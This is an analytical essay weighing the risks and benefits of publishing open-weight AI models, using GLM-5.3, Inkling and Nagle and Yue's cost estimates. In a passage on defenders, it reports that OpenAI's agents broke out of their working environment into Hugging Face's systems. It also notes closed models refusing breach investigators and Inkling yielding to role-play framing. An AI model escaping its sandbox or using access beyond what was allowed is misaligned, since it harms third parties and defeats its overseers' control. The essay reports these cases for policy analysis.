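If 5% of the people who get help complete an attack, publication adds three attacks with the strict host and half an attack with the lax one. This comparison makes publication look safer when the developer's own service is worse at stopping misuse, so an analyst should also estimate the risk with a competent host.

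Saxe infers the deterrent effect from how little attackers seemed to use AI agents, and doesn't count those who stayed away. Attackers did use closed models to some extent, and Saxe cites Anthropic's reports of a criminal who used its model for extortion-style hacking and of an espionage campaign that relied heavily on AI. These cases show that exposure doesn't deter everyone, but exposure still helps, because running the model allowed Anthropic to describe the attacks.

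OpenAI president Greg Brockman gave a broader warning on 17 August, while GLM-5.3 was still available only through Z.ai. He linked to Z.ai's launch page and said that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, and its own AI agents had broken into another company's systems a few weeks earlier. Brockman was making a forecast, and neither fact makes it wrong.

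### What attackers need besides the weights

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks such warnings leave out several steps. According to 4o4-ai's summary of his article on Mythos, he argues that a user needs computing power and tools, as well as the weights, to get a model's full real-world performance.

The computing power needed to run GLM-5.3 is a barrier for casual criminals but a small expense for organised ones. Saxe estimates that GLM-5.2, which has the same number of parameters, runs on eight H200s, high-end processors for data centres. Anthropic paid $4,400 for about 2,200 processor hours, or $2 each, so renting eight processors at that price would cost $16 an hour, or nearly $400 a day. Saxe expects smaller, compressed versions to need less computing power.

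But renting weakens the attacker's privacy. A company that rents out processors knows who is paying, and one that hosts the model may also monitor requests. A reader who replied to Saxe suggested this as a reason why more malicious users had not adopted DeepSeek's V4 models. Open weights therefore reduce an attacker's exposure most if the attacker owns the hardware or can pay through someone else.

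The marginal risk from the tools is harder to estimate. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert uses the example of an attack on Firefox that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3. The attack could steal files from anyone who visited a particular website. A criminal would still have to set up the site and get victims to visit it, but that is not very reassuring, because criminals have been luring people to websites for decades and the model supplied the step they were missing.

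### What defenders gained

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders who can't get access to Mythos. It launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, and promised to audit selected open-source projects and give their maintainers access to the model. Z.ai reports finding 2,436 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel. News reports disagree about how serious the flaws are. SC Media describes 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical.

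Z.ai could have provided all these services without publishing the weights, and had announced them while it still ran every copy. A use counts as a benefit of open weights only if it depends on having the model independently of its provider. The best-known example involves GLM-5.2 and Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their working environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. This happened during training, according to an account in ChinaTalk, or during an evaluation, according to the DeepLearning.AI article.

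Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 in its response to the breach. According to Axios, it turned to the model to investigate after guardrails on leading US models blocked its requests for help. *Media Monitor* gives the same reason, saying that questions about the attack triggered closed models' security filters. Baptista and Chen write that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 "to defend against" the attack, which could suggest that the model stopped the intruders. The other two accounts say it was used to analyze the incident, which is the safer reading. All three seem to rely on Hugging Face's own account, and its business depends on open models.

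The case shows that refusals can cause harm that test scores don't measure. An investigator has to show the model malicious code and ask what it does, and a filter can easily mistake this for an attack. But the closed models failed because of their rules, not a lack of skill, so a provider could have solved the problem by exempting verified investigators in advance. Open weights helped because nobody had arranged an exemption, and a company in the middle of a breach can't wait for an application to be approved.

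Saxe puts much more weight on defenders' access to strong models than the post's title suggests. The post appeared during the June export restriction on Anthropic's models, and Saxe objected that the government had taken the best closed model away from defenders while attackers could download GLM-5.2. Saxe would rather get strong models to defenders quickly, even if attackers sometimes get access to the closed ones too. On that view, monitored access is valuable mainly because it lets a provider serve many defenders while watching for attackers among them.

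### The search for real attacks

The test results don't show that GLM-5.3 has harmed anyone. By 6 October, more than a month after the weights were released, Blanco knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. Lambert had written that there was little public evidence that much had changed, and that even an open-weight Mythos in April would have brought "an acceleration" rather than a sudden jump in risk.

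A wave of disclosures, which some people called Black October, then revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP and the code-hosting platform GitLab. On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the earlier view, though with some nervousness, and conceded that "fine" might have been the wrong word for what was coming. The wave is poor evidence against GLM-5.3, because the researchers who disclosed the PHP flaws had used models from OpenAI and Google, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Attackers had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers by 26 October, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

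In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. Axios reported this on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, but did not name the model used. An open-source agent is often just the program that gives a model its instructions and tools, so the model itself may have been closed. The attack also came before GLM-5.3's weights were public, so their release cannot have caused it.

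Lambert also observes that public information links most documented AI-assisted attacks to closed models, not open ones. Saxe's argument explains why this would be so even if open models did more harm. Suppose attackers use closed models in 40 attacks and open models in 80. Investigators can identify the model in half of the closed-model attacks because providers keep logs, but in only a tenth of the open-model attacks, where they have no logs. The public record would then contain 20 attacks with closed models and eight with open ones, even though attackers used open models twice as often.

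Events in the weeks after the release are still evidence against the most dramatic predictions. Lambert quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. A model of similar ability at building attacks then became available to anyone, and no disaster on that scale was visible two months later. But Anthropic's partners and other defenders had spent the months before the release looking for flaws and fixing some of them, so this doesn't establish that publishing Mythos in April, without that warning, would have been harmless.

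### What would count as added harm

To attribute an attack to the release of GLM-5.3's weights, an investigator would need to know that the attacker used the model, perhaps from files on a seized server. The investigator would also need to know that the attacker ran a private copy and could not or would not have done the same through Z.ai's monitored service. If Kimi K3 would have worked as well, the attack counts as added harm when the baseline is a hosted GLM-5.3, but not when the baseline includes the open-weight models already in circulation. GLM-5.3 scored much higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, so Kimi K3 is less likely to have worked as well for attacks that require new exploits than for simple scams.

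Investigators could detect a rise in attacks statistically even if no single case proved it, but this would take time. Suppose there are normally 100 serious attacks a month and the release adds ten. Chance alone can move the monthly count by about 20 either way, so one month's count wouldn't reveal the increase. After four months, the extra 40 attacks would roughly equal the random variation in the total. Even that assumes investigators knew the earlier rate exactly and nothing else had changed, when in late 2026 much else was changing, including the closed models.

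A more practical comparison would follow individual flaws. Researchers could record the time between a fix becoming public and the first attack. They could then check whether that interval shortened more after the weights were released for the kinds of flaw GLM-5.3 handles well than for the kinds it handles badly. Other new models would affect both groups, though not necessarily equally.

Z.ai has the other part of the evidence. During the two weeks it hosted GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights, it could have counted the requests it blocked, the accounts it closed and the kinds of attack people tried. A developer that publishes such counts before release would at least show how much misuse its controls were stopping, a part of the risk that is almost impossible to observe afterwards.

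## Thinking Machines' Inkling and the weighing of benefits

Even good records of misuse cover only half of a release decision, because people also benefit from a model they can download. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company led by Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI, published the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026 and those of the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains how the company made the decision. It was published on 31 July, so outsiders couldn't hold the company to this reasoning before either release.

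### Two questions and a lenient baseline

Thinking Machines asks whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" around it is ready. To judge the model, the company considers which harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people can access it, and what happens when someone removes its guardrails. The ecosystem includes the organisations that have to patch their systems or catch attacks in progress, and the researchers who build better defences. The company's rule is to choose "the most open option the evidence supports". It might later publish a model it had held back if defences had improved.

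Kapoor and colleagues also considered defences, but mainly how defenders could respond to a release. Asking whether defenders are already prepared is a stricter test, and it suits a release that can't be reversed. But Thinking Machines has no measure of defenders' readiness and lists this among its unsolved problems.

For Inkling, the company mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that already posed by existing open-weight models, the most lenient of the common baselines. It justified this choice by saying that neither model was among the most capable at the frontier. It called staying behind the frontier of dangerous abilities "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility could make harm easier.

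### What the tests found

Thinking Machines' own tests covered weapons and hacking, general misuse, and harmful prompts in text, images and sound across 17 languages. The company reports that both models performed in line with other open-weight models. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. Like OpenAI with gpt-oss, Thinking Machines also fine-tuned its models to estimate the worst that others could do with them.

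Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concludes that the model posed no risk of material uplift beyond what was "already available in the open-weight ecosystem". However, testers found that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests framed as role-play or phrased indirectly. The company considers this normal for an open-weight model and recommends that businesses add their own filters, which an attacker would leave out.

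The model card has no scores for biology or hacking, so readers can't use it to compare Inkling with existing open-weight models on the capabilities that matter most. Its general scores are some indirect evidence that releasing Inkling added little risk. GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public for a month, beat Inkling by 40.1% to 29.7% on very hard exam questions and by 82.7% to 63.8% on command-line tasks. An attacker who wanted help with text or code could already download a better model.

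The case for Inkling-Small is less obvious, because it is much easier to run. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), a compressed version runs on two H200 processors, while the compressed Inkling needs eight. Yet the smaller model matched or beat the larger one on several programming and reasoning tests. The best argument for low added risk is that DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model of almost the same size, also scored 40 on the Artificial Analysis index.

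### What would have stopped the release

By the company's own reasoning, a finding of material added risk would have stopped the release, but the company did not say how much risk is material. At the end of July it planned to publish its stop conditions but had not yet done so, and it had not settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage of access to the next. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits and lists, among the problems for them to work on, how to estimate marginal risk, although the company had relied on such an estimate a few weeks earlier.

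Thinking Machines has not published a fixed threshold like the one OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, so its comparison with other open models does not limit cumulative risk. The question about the ecosystem might limit that risk, but only if someone measures whether defenders have fallen behind as models improved.

### Opening in stages

For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, with the option of stopping at any of them. Selected defenders would first use the model to find and fix weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it, and vetted researchers could examine its internal workings. Before anyone could download the weights, the public would get monitored access so that the company could see which kinds of misuse to expect.

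Hosted fine-tuning is the most distinctive stage. Customers of Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, can train a model on their own data while the company keeps the weights. This allows more misuse than an ordinary interface does, but the company can still watch for abuse and revoke access.

Inkling went through few of these stages. Outside testers had early access, but Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the weights were available on the day the company announced the model. Inkling-Small had a short preview while testing continued. These releases are consistent with the company's view that neither model added much risk, but the staged approach remains untried on a model dangerous enough to need it.

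### Removing dangerous abilities

The company also wants to know whether developers can remove dangerous abilities and keep general ones, for instance by filtering the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced medical ability about as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute. The effect grew with model size, but Inkling has 975 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as those models.

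In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien finds it hard to reconcile encouraging results from two research teams with negative ones from OpenAI. A commenter on the post objects that a truly intelligent model that knows ordinary chemistry should be able to work out the dangerous parts. Thinking Machines accepts that this could happen, and that dangerous and ordinary knowledge may overlap too much to separate cleanly.

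If filtering worked, it would lower the risk of a release while keeping most of the benefit. But it could also remove useful knowledge, as the choice of medicine shows. A hospital has little use for a model without medical knowledge, and a vaccine laboratory might have little use for one without knowledge of virology.

### What open weights add

The marginal benefit of a release is a subtraction, like marginal risk:

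marginal benefit = benefit with the release − benefit under the baseline

The marginal benefit of open weights is whatever they offer beyond closed access and the open models people already have. This can include private use, freedom to modify the model, lower prices, better research and less concentration of power. The size of each benefit depends on the baseline. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records gains a lot from open weights if the alternative is a chatbot, but much less if it could use Tinker, Thinking Machines' hosted fine-tuning service. Thinking Machines says that hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of openness, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells the service. If it is right, publishing the weights as well adds only the remaining benefits.

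Permanence is part of that remainder. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, about a third used at least one version that the provider had since shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used had been shut down, so nobody can repeat those experiments through an official service. Researchers and attackers can both keep using a downloaded model because its developer cannot withdraw it.

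But this benefit comes mostly from small models. Dong and colleagues found that 44% of the open-weight models of known size in their count had seven or eight billion parameters. Few university groups could run Inkling. Developers could also preserve old experiments by publishing a closed model's weights when they retire it, and by then stronger open models will often exist.

The effect on the distribution of power is harder to assess. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights spread the ability to develop, evaluate and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. Thinking Machines, for example, used data generated by Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, late in Inkling's training. Willison welcomed Inkling as a new American competitor to China's open models. But in a 2025 study of the market, all the heavily used open models came from companies, so openness has so far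 expanded the ability to run and change models more than the ability to train leading ones.

### Estimates in money and use

That study, Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), has the best available estimate of the savings. They used data from May to September 2025 from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many AI models. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones. Open models scored about 90% as high on difficult science questions but brought in only about 4% of revenue.

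For each week of the summer, they looked for closed models that had an open alternative with both a higher test score and a lower price. For example, Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on science and programming at about a tenth of the price. They calculated that switching would typically have saved customers 70.6% of all spending on OpenRouter. Applying that share to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion gives a saving of $24.8 billion for 2025.

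Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more users of open models would have spent if those models had not existed. Buying the cheapest closed model of equal or better quality would have cost them an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion. This estimate is closer to the benefit open models actually provided. The larger figure counts savings that customers could have had from models already public, so it is a poor measure of the value of publishing another one.

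Both figures have weaknesses. OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market or less, and its customers may not be typical. Test scores omit reliability, legal protection and the cost of switching, any of which could justify a higher price. The estimates also leave out private copies, fine-tuned models and ideas that other developers borrow. The reverse calculation assumes that closed models would cost the same without open competition, so its result is probably too low. Part of what customers save is a loss to sellers, so not all of the saving is a gain to society.

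Use of open models has grown since then, but the figures vary widely. The investor Tunguz reports a much higher share on OpenRouter. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers the company's own request-routing service, and Fortune (2026) cites spending data from Ramp's business customers.

| Data | What it counts | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | Tokens | 21% |
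| OpenRouter, 2026 | Tokens | 69% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | Tokens | 36% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | Spending at list prices | 8.6% |
| Ramp, July 2026 | AI-buying businesses that pay for platforms serving open models | 6.1% |

Token shares exaggerate the value of open models because people use cheap models for large, routine jobs. On Vercel's service, customers can switch models by changing one line of code, yet Anthropic received 65% of spending for 30% of the tokens. Those customers presumably saw something in the expensive models that the cheap ones lacked, which is a reason to think the $24.8 billion figure is too high.

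### The same baseline on both sides

If an equally good open model already exists, a new one adds little risk but also little benefit. A developer can hide this by using two baselines, comparing the risk with existing open models and the benefit with expensive closed ones. The release then appears to add no danger and to save customers a lot of money, though they could have saved nearly as much with the open model they already had. Critics can make the opposite mistake by comparing the risk with a world without AI and the benefit with the best existing open model.

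However, a model can match its rivals in dangerous abilities and still offer something new. In the Inkling-Small card, Inkling scored 56.6% on one audio test, compared with 30.4% for MiMo V2.5, the best of the other open models with audio scores. That improvement helps someone building a voice assistant, and it might also help someone planning telephone fraud.

The comparison can also show that a benefit doesn't come from openness. On the harmless requests in a safety test called FORTRESS, Inkling scored 95.9% and Claude Fable 5 only 55.1%, which suggests that Claude refused many of them. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, scored 98.1%, so users could avoid those refusals without an open-weight model.

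### Release now, later or never

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for a rigorous cost-benefit analysis before any release of weights, but the academic framework for marginal risk has no step for one. An example with invented numbers shows how such an analysis could work. Suppose a developer already offers a model through an interface and is deciding whether to publish the weights. A rival will publish an equally capable model in a year, so only the first year counts. Publishing would bring $100 million in benefits. There is also a 1% chance that the model is dangerous in a way nobody has noticed, in which case publishing it would cause $8 billion of harm. The benefits and any harm would be spread evenly over the year.

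If the developer publishes now, the expected harm is $80 million and the expected net gain is $20 million. Waiting six months halves the benefit and the harm, so the net gain falls to $10 million if the developer learns nothing.

But suppose six months of monitored use and testing would expose three out of four dangerous models, without false alarms, and the developer would keep their weights private. The chance of publishing a dangerous model falls to 0.25%, and the expected harm to $10 million (0.0025 × $4 billion). The expected benefit stays close to $50 million, so the net gain is about $40 million, twice as much as from publishing now. Waiting has this advantage only because the developer can act on what it learns. In this example, waiting is better if it would expose more than about a quarter of dangerous models.

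The table repeats the calculation for other chances of danger, in millions of dollars.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Publish now | Publish after six months unless danger appears | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +92 | +49 | 0 |
| 1% | +20 | +40 | 0 |
| 10% | −700 | −54 | 0 |

Each option is best in one row, so the decision depends on a probability that the developer can hardly measure. It also depends on when the rival publishes. If the rival will publish in three months instead of twelve, publishing now at a 1% chance of danger adds $25 million of benefit and $20 million of expected harm, a net gain of only $5 million. Publishing after six months would then add nothing.

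### What the sum leaves out

Benefits show up every month in records such as downloads and invoices, while the worst harms may never have happened before. In the example, the model is harmless 99 times out of 100, and in each of those cases a developer who waited loses $50 million and sees no benefit from waiting. A company that learns only from experience will probably conclude that caution is a waste. Some benefits are just as hard to measure, though, and anyone who counts unproven catastrophes should also count unproven gains, such as a safety technique that researchers could discover only by studying open weights.

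A total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The $100 million might be $1,000 each for 100,000 businesses, while the harm falls on the patients of a few hospitals that never used the model. The businesses could in principle compensate the patients and still be better off, but they have no obligation to do so. This is one argument for the liability rule that Gopal and colleagues proposed.

The gains may not go where supporters expect, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes open weights as critical to most of the world's population taking part in AI, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But Dong and colleagues found that in language research, countries that relied more on open-weight models tended to be richer. Use of closed models was least correlated with wealth, perhaps because customers don't need their own powerful computers.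 These are correlations from one academic field, but they suggest that free weights help less when people can't afford the hardware to run them.

### The value of waiting, and its price

Economists call the ability to postpone an irreversible step a real option. Like a financial option, it has value because its owner can wait for new information and then decide not to act. *Real Option AI* (2025) uses this idea to explain why AI companies often go quiet for long periods and then make a large release. But the company in that model considers its own interests, and most of the harm from published weights would fall on others, so a company may wait less time than would be best for society.

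Delaying a release is most useful when the model is far ahead of what attackers have. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares giving a new model to everyone at once with giving it to defenders first, while attackers stay one generation behind. Its calculations cover five closed models from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, and the result depends more on the size of the improvement between models than on how capable they are. The inputs came from a panel of language models acting as experts, so the general pattern is more credible than the exact values. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that defenders' head start helps less if attackers have substitutes, or if few defenders get access and act on what they learn. Inkling was weaker than GLM-5.2 on most tests, so by this reasoning a long delay would have achieved little.

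A delay has its own drawbacks, and some of them are irreversible too. On Vercel's service, 81% of the tokens in July 2026 were processed by models that had not been available there six months earlier, so a developer that waits half a year may publish something few people still want. Defenders who find they can't use closed models, as Hugging Face did during its breach, go without help in the meantime. Customers may also settle on a rival's open model that its developer tested less.

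A developer could delay a release indefinitely, because another month of testing could always reveal something. Thinking Machines acknowledges that the stages have to move quickly enough for defenders' lessons to remain useful. A developer can limit the delay by announcing how long it will wait and which findings would make it keep the weights private. Z.ai gave an approximate date for GLM-5.3 but did not say which findings would make it withhold the weights, while Thinking Machines has promised stop conditions without saying how long any stage should last.
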